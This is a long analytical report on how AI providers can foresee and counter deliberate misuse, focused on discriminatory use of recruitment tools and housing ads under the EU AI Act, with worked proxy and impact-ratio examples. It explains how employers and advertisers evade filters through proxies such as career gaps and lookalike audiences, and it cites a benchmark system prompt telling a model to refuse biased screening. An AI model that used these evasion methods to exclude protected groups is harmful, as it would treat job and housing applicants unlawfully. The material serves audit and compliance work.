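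*Farsight* (2024) gives such suggestions to developers while they build an application on a language model. It shows them news reports of related incidents and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. For a classifier that detects toxic comments, it suggested that moderators might use the classifier to find abuse and that hate groups, submitting the same comments, might use it to find recruits.

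In the Farsight study, participants typically tried to work out why the model had made such a suggestion, then judged whether it was likely and relevant. Many went on to think of harms of their own. One, who saw "teachers" listed among the people affected by a mathematics tutoring app, added that teachers might struggle to fit the app into their lessons. Participants disagreed about whether to count harm to people who do not use a product, such as pupils who fall behind because they lack the app. These observations show how people come up with ideas and judge them, but not which harms later occurred.

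*ECHO* (2025) is more systematic. It lists the groups of people affected in a given field, pairs each group with each type of AI bias, and writes a short scenario for every pair. People and language models then pick from a list the harms they expect in each scenario. This measures perceived harm, and covering every pair makes it harder to overlook a group. But every scenario starts with a biased system, so the method would probably miss a landlord who uses an unbiased system to discriminate.

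*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment, using a system that draws on 2,034 recorded incidents and 10,443 AI products. When a developer describes a new product, the system retrieves the past incidents that seem most relevant and has a language model explain how something similar might happen again.

To rank the incidents, it compares each one with the product on eight features. Each match adds a fixed weight to the incident's score, for example 1.178 for the same type of technology, 1.058 for the same field of application and 0.489 for the same way of interacting with users. Similarity between the written descriptions of the product and the incident also adds to the score, and a function then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues derived the weights from 40,000 pairs of products and incidents that the language model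 GPT-4o had rated for relevance.

They tested the ranking on 50 other products against a simpler method that compares only the written descriptions. GPT-4o, which was not told which method had selected which incident, picked the new system's selection in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, the new system selected a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method selected one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The phishing case is more useful to a company whose customers send bulk email.

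Tang and colleagues also tried the system on 150 products from the 20 months after its original data ended, and it won 128 of the 150 comparisons (85.3%). This shows that the system still finds relevant incidents for newer products, but not that it can predict misuse, because nobody checked whether those products were later misused in similar ways. GPT-4o supplied both the training ratings and the verdicts, so the system may have learned what GPT-4o rates as relevant. One of the researchers judged 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

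In a separate study, 21 graduate students and researchers with AI experience each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks. They then used RiskLens and could revise the diagram. On average, they rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, clarity and their own confidence. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the problem. Product teams with a launch date to meet also have more reason than these participants to dismiss an inconvenient suggestion.

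To test how well it predicts misuse, a provider would have to finalise its list before release and compare it with the misuse it discovers afterwards. Suppose the letting company lists 40 kinds of misuse, and a year later it has found ten kinds through its logs and complaints, six of which are on the list. The company foresaw 60% of the kinds of misuse it knows about. The other 34 entries are harder to judge, because some may never have happened, the company's measures may have prevented some, and others may have left no trace.

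### Predictions compared with recorded misuse

No large study has made this comparison product by product, but two studies have compared what developers or companies warned about with what later appeared in incident records.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the rest and compared them with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 real incidents from the AI Incident Database.

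Developers wrote mostly about technical problems, such as a model's limitations, safety and bias, which account for more than half of recorded harms. Researchers paid more attention to governance, effects on society and the loss of human control over decisions, which together make up less than 15% of incidents. Both groups gave too little weight to malicious use and misinformation, which make up the largest share of incidents, and said little about fraud and manipulation. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

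That explanation is only partly convincing. People have long used new means of communication for fraud, so a developer can expect some fraud without predicting who will commit it. Many developers may regard fraud as someone else's responsibility. A model card describes a model, and its author may not know whether a customer will use the model to build a letting assistant or a game.

The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which cover sudden events with an identifiable victim better than gradual changes, so it would also be unfair to conclude that researchers exaggerated the risks to society. The study compares broad categories, so it cannot show whether the developers of a particular model foresaw what its users did. A developer who warns of "bias" probably means the model's own errors, and may never have considered a customer who wants to discriminate.

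The second comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), matched AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed in their filings. In about half of the matched incidents, none of the companies had previously disclosed that type of risk. Before 2023, the incidents whose type of risk had been disclosed in advance mostly involved people relying too much on AI or systems performing unreliably.

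The matching seems sound. Two coders, one of them the language model Claude Fable 5.1, each checked 94 incidents that counted as disclosed, and each found that the company's text described the actual harm in 89 of them. Any wrong matches would mean that companies had missed more than half of the incidents. But a company may foresee a risk and leave it out of its filings, so the study measures what companies were willing to say in public. A provider's internal risk assessment under Article 9 could be better, or at least more candid.

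Discriminatory repurposing is especially likely to escape both kinds of record. The careful landlord sends rejected applicants a polite refusal, and they have no reason to suspect that software was involved, so their cases don't reach newspapers or databases. A provider that finds few such incidents therefore has little reason to think they are rare.

### The draft US guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted voluntary guidance known as NIST AI 800-1. It covers "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. NIST published a first draft in 2024 and a second for public comment in January 2025, the month President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidance.

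Under the second draft, developers forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it. They do this by studying similar models already in use, including how often people misuse them. They then write "threat profiles", which resemble misuse cases but break the action into a chain of tasks and show where the model would help.

The rental fraud shows why the chain is useful. The fraudster has to find photographs of a flat, place an advertisement, persuade applicants and receive their money. A language model helps mainly with persuasion, so checks by the advertising site or the bank might prevent more fraud than a filter on the model.

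For each profile, developers estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm, counting only what the model adds to the tools criminals already have. They then test the model and its safeguards, decide whether to release it, and monitor how people use it. The draft also recommends comparing earlier predictions with the actual effects of similar models where information is available. If developers made these comparisons routinely and published the results, they would supply much of the evidence that the experiments lack.

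In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) objected that the draft did not explain how to estimate risk. They wanted NIST to say who should make the estimates, whether to express them in numbers and how to combine them. They also asked developers to check that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. A model can score well on a test of dangerous knowledge because it has memorised the answers, and even a knowledgeable model may be of little help to a user.

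For these reasons, Schuett and colleagues thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They preferred limits based on what a model can do, which developers can test more reliably. They also wanted companies to report near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. Near misses would help developers predict misuse because they reveal a weakness before it harms anyone.

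CDT and Data & Society raised the more basic objection that the first draft excluded bias and discrimination. They argued that people can deliberately misuse a model to discriminate, for instance in deciding who receives a resource, and that the omission would suggest to developers that such misuse matters less. The second draft does cover nonconsensual sexual images, which mostly target women. But it is still limited to deliberate harm to public safety or national security, and refers developers to other guidance for other risks. It would not cover the landlord who rejects foreign tenants or the hurried agent, whose misuse is not malicious.

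### Expert judgements on discrimination

Where records are poor, providers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 types of AI risk, but judged severity only for those they claimed to know about. One hundred claimed expertise in unfair discrimination.

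For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Discrimination was not among the five risks they considered most severe, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. But they gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical measures against it. For unequal treatment, "catastrophic" meant global systemic oppression.

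These percentages are best read as expressions of concern. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Of the experts, 79% came from Europe or North America. The study also did not cover which protective measures work, so its results can't be used to choose between an input filter and a design change.

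The experts' written comments give more detail on deliberate discrimination than their scores do. One wrote that governments and organisations already deliberately use AI to discriminate on a large scale, but thought practical measures could at least keep this from spreading. Another argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because a general-purpose tool, like a knife, cannot be both harmless and useful. A third pointed out that the person refused a loan or a job is usually not the system's user, and so is easy to overlook.

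The study's categories also make deliberate discrimination easy to overlook. Its definition of discrimination, unequal treatment "by AI", does not distinguish a biased system from a fair system used by a biased person. Its separate category of risks from malicious actors covers disinformation, surveillance, weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, but does not mention discrimination. A provider working through such a list could test its model for bias and its safeguards against criminals without considering how a prejudiced but otherwise ordinary customer might use the product.

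## A recruitment tool used to exclude protected groups

A prejudiced employer can easily misuse recruitment software, because its ordinary purpose is to narrow many applicants down to a few. The AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 providers of such software will have to assess foreseeable misuse under Article 9. A provider can recognise a request for "men only" from its wording, but a request for applicants without career gaps may exclude many of the same women, and the provider cannot tell from the wording whether the employer intended that.

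### From CV to shortlist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages in a recruitment system built on a language model. The system first parses CVs and job descriptions, which come in many layouts, to extract details such as qualifications and dates of employment. In the second stage, representation learning, it converts this text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. To score an applicant, the system measures how closely the CV's vector matches the job's, or a language model recommends a score directly. The system then ranks the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make the final decision.

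A single request to a large language model can cover extraction, comparison and scoring. This saves work but makes it harder to trace an unfair score to its cause.

An employer can influence the result by wording the job description to favour one group, telling the model how to score, setting a filter for the shortlist, or rejecting people by name at the end. The provider could examine the first three because they pass through its software, but it has nothing to examine if a recruiter discards every foreign name from a fair shortlist.

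### What the provider can ask and find out

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to write HR-RAI, a toolkit for providers of such systems. The toolkit, published in November 2026, breaks the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

In answering question 9.2.b.3, the provider lists the foreseeable misuse scenarios, the likelihood and potential harms of each, and how and where in the pipeline it addresses them. This implies that the provider does something about each misuse, which matches the broad reading of Article 9. For example, a provider might enter "recruiter excludes career gaps to avoid hiring mothers" and locate the problem at the shortlist filter.

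To assess such an entry, the provider also has to state which parts of a CV it assumes will predict job performance, and whether its test data measure skills the job needs or only proxies for them. It can use an ablation test, which deletes one item from a CV and measures how much the score changes. If removing a two-year gap raises an applicant's score from 55 to 80, the system penalises gaps even when no recruiter has asked it to. The provider has to decide which output patterns to treat as warning signs, such as the systematic rejection of applicants from one linguistic background.

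These questions don't come with answers, so whoever answers question 9.2.b.3 still has to think of the prejudiced customer themselves. Punzi and colleagues have yet to evaluate the toolkit in real recruitment settings. They also plan to involve affected people and civil society groups in future work, because only researchers and the bank's staff took part in writing it.

The provider of the recruitment system depends on the supplier of its language model for some answers. The AI Act sets out what the supplier must disclose in two annexes. Under Annex XII, the provider receives high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Annex XI covers more, including a detailed account of the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, but the supplier has to disclose this only to the authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose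 models largely keeps this division.

A provider that finds that the model penalizes career gaps can measure the penalty but may never learn why the model applies it. The supplier may also update the model at any time, so a test result from March may no longer hold in June.

The Act tries to fill this gap with contracts. Under Article 25(4), as the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, the two companies must specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply fully. Punzi and colleagues expect such agreements to help the two companies share responsibility. But they note that suppliers of general-purpose models typically have more bargaining power than the companies building on those models, and that the EU's AI Office had not yet published the voluntary template terms the Act encourages it to develop.

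This lack of information matters most for bias in the model itself. A provider that wants to know how employers might deliberately misuse its product would learn more from its customers and from rejected applicants than from the model supplier.

### Accidental bias and deliberate exclusion

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, distinguishes five ways AI can discriminate unintentionally from its deliberate use to discriminate. Unintentional discrimination can come from how developers define a good result, label the training data, collect the data, or choose features, or from proxies they let into the system.

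An employer might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people from immigrant families tend to be poorer and live further from work, they will be late more often because of traffic and missed connections, and a recruitment tool that uses this definition will rank them lower even if they do the job better. In the 1980s a British medical school developed a program to sort applications, using its past admission decisions as examples. Those decisions had disadvantaged women and people from immigrant families, and the program did the same.

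An employer that discovers this kind of bias by accident has reason to want it fixed, and can share its data with the provider and accept a correction. An employer that excludes people deliberately will hide its reasons, and may choose a criterion because it looks neutral. The harm to the applicant can be the same, but the provider can expect cooperation only from the employer that wants the bias fixed.

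The case against the iTutorGroup companies is a rare documented example of deliberate exclusion. The companies hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In a 2022 lawsuit, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant submitted the same application again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. In 2023 the companies agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case while denying wrongdoing.

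An input control could have stopped this rule, because the software needed a date of birth to apply it. Without that field, the companies would have had to estimate age from something else, such as the year an applicant finished school. The next section describes what happened when Facebook removed sensitive advertising options for a similar reason. Here, though, the companies controlled their own software, so there was no separate provider to remove the field. They also wrote the ages into the rule, which left far more evidence than a more careful employer would have left.

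### Discriminatory instructions to language models

A recruiter can tell a language model to exclude applicants from a protected group. One defence is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider gives the model before any user makes a request. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for assistants with narrowly defined jobs, includes a system prompt for a recruitment assistant. The prompt forbids discriminatory filtering and tells the model to refuse if a user asks it to "simulate biased screening".

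The benchmark mainly tests whether an assistant refuses requests unrelated to its job, such as a question about hacking during a job interview. That ability is only loosely related to discrimination. An instruction to exclude everyone over fifty is on topic for a recruitment assistant, so a model could be excellent at staying on topic and still follow it.

A more relevant experiment varied the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who both work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had six models act as a recruiter scoring candidates and, separately, as a job seeker deciding whether to apply. Some advertisements contained "coded-exclusion" language, which signals who is unwelcome without openly banning them.

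With this wording, the models playing recruiters gave non-White candidates lower scores. The effect sizes ranged from 0.646 to 0.758 on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. The models playing non-White job seekers also became less interested in applying. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as ambition and dominance, had a milder effect, lowering women's scores with an effect size of 0.309. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this penalty.

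An employer could therefore shift a model's scores against a group without giving it any instruction about that group, and a filter for references to race would let such an advertisement through. The experiment does not show that the models understood and followed an employer's wishes. They may have reacted to associations between certain words and groups in their training data. The effect on the applicant is the same either way, but a provider would need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because training a model to refuse discriminatory requests would do little about such associations.

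The six models, which include Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, are from families released in 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may behave differently. The results still matter because employers can run open-weight models like these on their own computers, where no provider checks the requests.

Neither study measures how often a model complies when a recruiter openly asks it to exclude a group. A provider could test this by giving its system the same CVs under each of four instructions: a neutral one, an open request to exclude women, a hint such as "someone without family distractions", and a request to exclude career gaps. The provider could count refusals of the open request. For the other instructions, it would have to compare the rankings, because the system may have no apparent reason to refuse.

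### A career gap as a proxy for sex

This example, with invented figures, shows why the last of those instructions is the hardest to handle. An employer receives applications from 500 women and 500 men, and 30% of the women and 6% of the men have a career gap of more than a year. The provider's input filter blocks any mention of sex, so a recruiter who wants fewer women asks the system to exclude everyone with such a gap.

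The system removes 150 women and 30 men, which leaves 350 women and 470 men. It then treats the remaining applicants equally and shortlists 20% of each group, or 70 women and 94 men. The selection rates are:

- Women: 70 ÷ 500 = 14%
- Men: 94 ÷ 500 = 18.8%

The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 14 ÷ 18.8 = 0.745. Under a guideline US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 (four fifths) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb for when to investigate further, and a ratio below it does not prove discrimination. The 20% shortlisting rate does not affect the ratio, because the gap rule had already caused all the inequality.

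Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a gap reveals about an applicant's sex. Before the recruiter looks at the CV, the probability that an applicant is a woman is 0.5. If the CV has a gap, it becomes:

P(woman | gap) = (0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.18 ≈ **0.83**

Now suppose that the CV also has a second sign, such as a period of part-time work, which appears for 40% of women and 10% of men. Assume that the two signs are conditionally independent, meaning that among women, those with a gap are no more likely than the others to have worked part-time, and the same is true among men. Then:

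P(woman | both signs) = (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.060 ÷ 0.063 ≈ **0.95**

Sixty women and three men have both signs. Real signs often overlap, since caring for a child can cause both a gap and part-time work. Overlapping signs usually add less information than this calculation suggests, but a full CV contains many more than two signs.

A proxy that identifies women more accurately does not necessarily exclude more of them. The table compares three rules the recruiter could use, again assuming that the system shortlists the same share of the women and men who remain.

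| Rule | Women excluded | Men excluded | Women as a share of those excluded | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exclude anyone with a gap | 150 | 30 | 83% | 0.745 |
| Exclude anyone with both signs | 60 | 3 | 95% | 0.885 |
| Exclude anyone with either sign | 290 | 77 | 79% | 0.496 |

The rule that requires both signs removes almost only women, yet its impact ratio is above 0.8. An employer could use it to exclude women deliberately and still satisfy the guideline. Conversely, an employer with no wish to exclude women might use the gap rule and fall below 0.8.

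### Why a filter can't identify a pretext

A hospital might exclude surgeons who have not operated for a year because it needs someone with recent practice. Another employer might exclude people with career gaps because it expects mothers to take more leave. Both could type the same request. Under EU and US law, an employer can sometimes defend a criterion that disadvantages one group if the job requires it. To tell a lawful criterion from a pretext, someone would need information that is not in the request: what the job involves, whether a less harmful test would serve the purpose, and whether the employer overlooks gaps in men's careers.

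The provider could add "career gap" to its blocked terms, but a recruiter could then ask for "continuous employment since 2020" or for the longest uninterrupted experience. Blocking all these phrases would increase recall but also raise the false positive rate, because it would obstruct the hospital too. Similarly, if the original filter blocks any mention of sex, it also blocks a recruiter who asks whether the shortlist treats women fairly.

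### Who is liable: Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, job applicants are trying to hold Workday, whose recruitment software thousands of organisations use, liable for the software's effects. Derek Mobley sued the company, claiming that its screening tools had unlawfully rejected his applications to more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). US discrimination law covers employers' agents, and the court accepted that Workday might be one if its customers had delegated hiring functions to it.

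Mobley's federal claims concern disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The applicants therefore do not have to prove motive, which is usually the hardest part of showing that an employer deliberately used a proxy.

According to the court's text in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs claim that Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. If so, a prejudiced recruiter would not need a filter, because ordinary rejections would train the tool. Nobody has proved this, and the tool is not among the three features that Workday, in its latest brief, treats as the subject of the dispute.

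In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to bring an age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for preliminary approval as a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Judge Rita Lin allowed further claims in June 2026, this time under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also let one plaintiff argue, without deciding whether the argument is correct, that hiring tools use medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as proxies for poor health. A career gap could therefore be a proxy for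 disability as well as sex. In July the court also refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that allowed the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The applicants have had less success obtaining evidence. In May 2026 the court held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own that data under their contracts with Workday (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that legal privilege also protected the data from Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had curated it.

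On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers decide whom to reject, and that each chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the case contains no ages.

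Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is fairly weak evidence, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful, and a list of failures does little to show whether one group fails more often. In the invented example, 86% of women and 81.2% of men miss the shortlist, and a few of their stories would not reveal that difference. Finding a difference by age would require the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

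The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. The case already shows that US courts may treat providers as more than suppliers of a neutral tool. It also shows that a contract leaving all applicant data with the customer can make it hard for anyone, including the provider, to check the results.

### Audits, fixed criteria, logs and human review

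Providers can't detect a pretext from the request alone, so they have to consider measures that work at other points. Each of these measures depends on the employer in some way.

| Measure | What it can detect or prevent | What the employer must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Unequal selection rates, whatever caused them | Final decisions and data on applicants' protected characteristics |
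| Fixed job-related criteria | Rules that the job does not justify | An honest account of what the job requires |
| Logging | Who applied which filter, and when | Screening inside the system and access to its records |
| Human review | Individual rejections that make no sense | Independent reviewers with enough time and authority |

An outcome audit compares how often the employer selects people from different groups. It could flag the gap rule even if nobody suspected that gaps were the cause, but it would be less likely to flag the rule that requires both signs. It also needs enough applicants. If 50 women and 50 men apply and the employer shortlists seven women and nine men, the impact ratio is 0.78, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. A provider could combine data from many employers for a larger sample, although one employer's discrimination might then disappear in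 the average.

With fixed criteria, the employer has to choose its requirements before it sees any applications and connect each one to a task in the job. The provider could enforce this by offering a menu of requirements with no option for career gaps, and by making an employer that needs recent practice explain why. The hospital could still ask for recent operations, which is what it needs, but the other employer would have to invent a reason, which a court or regulator could later test. The measure is much weaker if the product also accepts free text, because the recruiter can type in the missing option.

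A log might show that a recruiter applies the gap filter only when many women have applied, or removes it when it would exclude a favoured man, but logging doesn't prevent misuse by itself. HR-RAI's examples of suitable evidence include records of the system's inputs and outputs and automatic alerts when a fairness measure passes a set limit. The AI Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, whereas the proposed classes in the Workday case cover applications over six years. A recruiter can also avoid the log by exporting the applications to a spreadsheet and filtering them there.

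Human review often begins with the shortlist, which omits the people a filter excluded. To catch misuse, a reviewer should also see a sample of rejected applications, preferably with an explanation of what would have changed each result. An explanation such as "Shortlisted if the gap were under a year" would alert the reviewer to the rule. But Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people may simply approve a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skills to assess it, or want to avoid responsibility. If the recruiter who set the filter also reviews its results, this offers no protection against deliberate exclusion.

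All these measures work better if the assessment follows a job application from start to finish. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, tried this with a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. They drew the provider's system and the organisation's hiring process as a network, showing the inputs and result of each decision, so that an assessor can trace how a distortion in one step affects later ones. If the employer disclosed the spreadsheet filter, it would appear on such a diagram as a separate step between the provider's ranking and the interview. A fairness test of the ranking alone would miss it. The paper evaluates the method and does not report how fair the recruitment process was or how often employers depart from the provider's intended use.

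### The data an audit needs

To calculate the impact ratio in the example, an auditor has to know which applicants are women. If the provider has removed sex from every CV to prevent discrimination, the gap rule still has an effect, but the auditor can no longer measure it. The provider can avoid this conflict by storing each applicant's sex separately, so that it is unavailable to recruiters and the scoring system but a few authorised people can use it later to compare the results.

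Some tests do not need real applicants' data. A provider can submit two invented CVs that differ in one detail, such as an employment gap, and compare the scores, much as the iTutorGroup applicant did with a date of birth. This shows whether the system penalises gaps, but not how many women the employer loses as a result. To estimate that, the auditor needs to know how common gaps are among the women and men who applied.

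EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor could study the gap rule's effect on women under the ordinary rules for personal data. An audit for ethnic discrimination needs a stronger legal basis. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus published in July 2026, provided one by adding Article 4a to the AI Act.

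The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The lawmakers explain that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias. An employer that adds its own filter to a fair ranking fits this description. Article 4a already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for the high-risk duties.

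The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and strong security and privacy measures protect it, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
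- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
- The organisation records why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The limits on re-use matter especially here, because a list of applicants' ethnic origins would also help someone who wanted to exclude certain groups. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, when they recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

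The ban on sharing sensitive data may make recruitment tools harder to audit. An employer often knows whom it hired and may have asked about ethnic origin, while the provider knows how the system scored each applicant. If the employer can't send the sensitive data to the provider, it could instead obtain the scores and compare them across ethnic groups itself. But a small employer may lack the skills to do this, and it leaves the audit in the hands of the organisation whose conduct is in question.

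Article 4a also does not require deployers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for it, but a provider that uses another company's model without training it further has to examine only its test data. It could finish that examination before any customer sets a filter. To find out what employers do with the system afterwards, the provider would have to rely on post-market monitoring and on contracts that require customers to supply the results.

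## Facebook's removal of sensitive advertising options

Employers and landlords can also exclude people before anyone applies, by controlling who sees an advertisement. On Facebook, this can happen at two stages. During targeting, the advertiser chooses an audience, for example by location or interests. During delivery, Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, first removed sensitive targeting options. A later settlement with the US government required it to correct delivery as well.

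### ProPublica's test ad

In October 2016 reporters at the US news organisation ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. They aimed it at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. The ad did not offer a home, but a landlord could have used the same settings for one that did. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on race.

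Facebook does not ask its members about their race. It assigned the affinities based on the pages and posts they had liked, so the category was a proxy, though advertisers could see from its label which group it stood for. Steve Satterfield, a policy manager at Facebook, replied that the company prohibited advertisers from using the options to discriminate. He added that an advertiser might exclude a group for a legitimate reason, such as to show an English ad to everyone outside the Hispanic category and compare the results with those of a Spanish version.

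That explains why the option existed, but Facebook could still have predicted the misuse, because publishers had dealt with discriminatory housing ads for decades. The New York Times lost a lawsuit under the Fair Housing Act in 1989 and agreed to review such ads before printing them. The newspaper's software rejects phrases such as "whites only" and highlights possible code words, such as "near churches", for a person to check. The same filter would have missed the discrimination in a neutrally worded Facebook ad, because the exclusion was in the audience settings. But those settings were a fixed menu, so Facebook could remove the option.

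### Blocked categories and the routes around them

In November 2016 Facebook announced that advertisers could no longer use ethnicity as a filter for housing, employment or credit ads, as *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reports. A year later ProPublica again submitted housing ads that excluded protected groups, and Facebook approved every one within minutes, according to FlowingData's *Facebook still allowed race exclusion for housing advertisers* (2017).

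Later that month, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told members of Congress in a letter that the company was disabling the option to exclude these groups until it could better prevent inappropriate use. Fortune's *Facebook suspends ad targeting that allows for discrimination* (2017) quotes the letter. The 2016 restriction could work only if Facebook recognised which ads offered housing, jobs or credit. Disabling the option for advertisers in general meant Facebook no longer had to identify those ads.

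Many of the targeting options Facebook still permitted could produce the same exclusion as the banned ones. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher and colleagues, 2018) examined these remaining methods. Citing that research, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that the platform offered more than 1,000 predefined attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones.

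A landlord who wanted only white tenants could, for example, target ads at an interest more common among white people. The landlord could also upload names and addresses from a mostly white neighbourhood, which Facebook would match to its members. Facebook could then find people similar to those members, known as a "lookalike audience". None of these methods requires the landlord to mention race. Speicher and colleagues therefore argued that a platform should judge discrimination by who is in the resulting audience instead of by which attributes the advertiser selected.

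### The 2019 settlement

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other organisations sued Facebook in March 2018 for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing their ads. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by age, sex, postcode and some related attributes. Facebook began requiring advertisers in the United States to declare such ads in December 2019, and extended the requirement to ads reaching Canada in 2020 and Europe in 2021.

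Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer guide updated in May 2026, lists the current restrictions. An advertiser in one of these categories must include all genders and generally everyone from 18 to over 65, though local rules may require a different age range for credit ads in Europe. The advertiser can't select postcodes or exclude places, and in the United States the area around a chosen point must have a radius of at least 15 miles. That area covers about 700 square miles, which makes it hard to pick out one neighbourhood. Advertisers also can't exclude people by interest, and can include only interests from an approved list. The system returns an error if they try to use a forbidden option.

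There is a good case for removing these fields. In 2016 a landlord with no technical skill could exclude three ethnic groups by selecting them from a menu. Now a landlord has to find a proxy or compile a list, which takes more effort and leaves better evidence of intent. Meta also doesn't have to work out why someone wants to exclude women from a job ad, because nobody can select that option.

The restrictions also affect advertisers with good intentions. A building firm that employs few women can't aim a job ad at women to recruit more of them. The restrictions depend on Meta knowing what an ad is for. Advertisers declare the category, and Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for ads in the wrong one. If a landlord declares a housing ad as an ordinary ad and Meta misses it, the landlord can still use the removed options.

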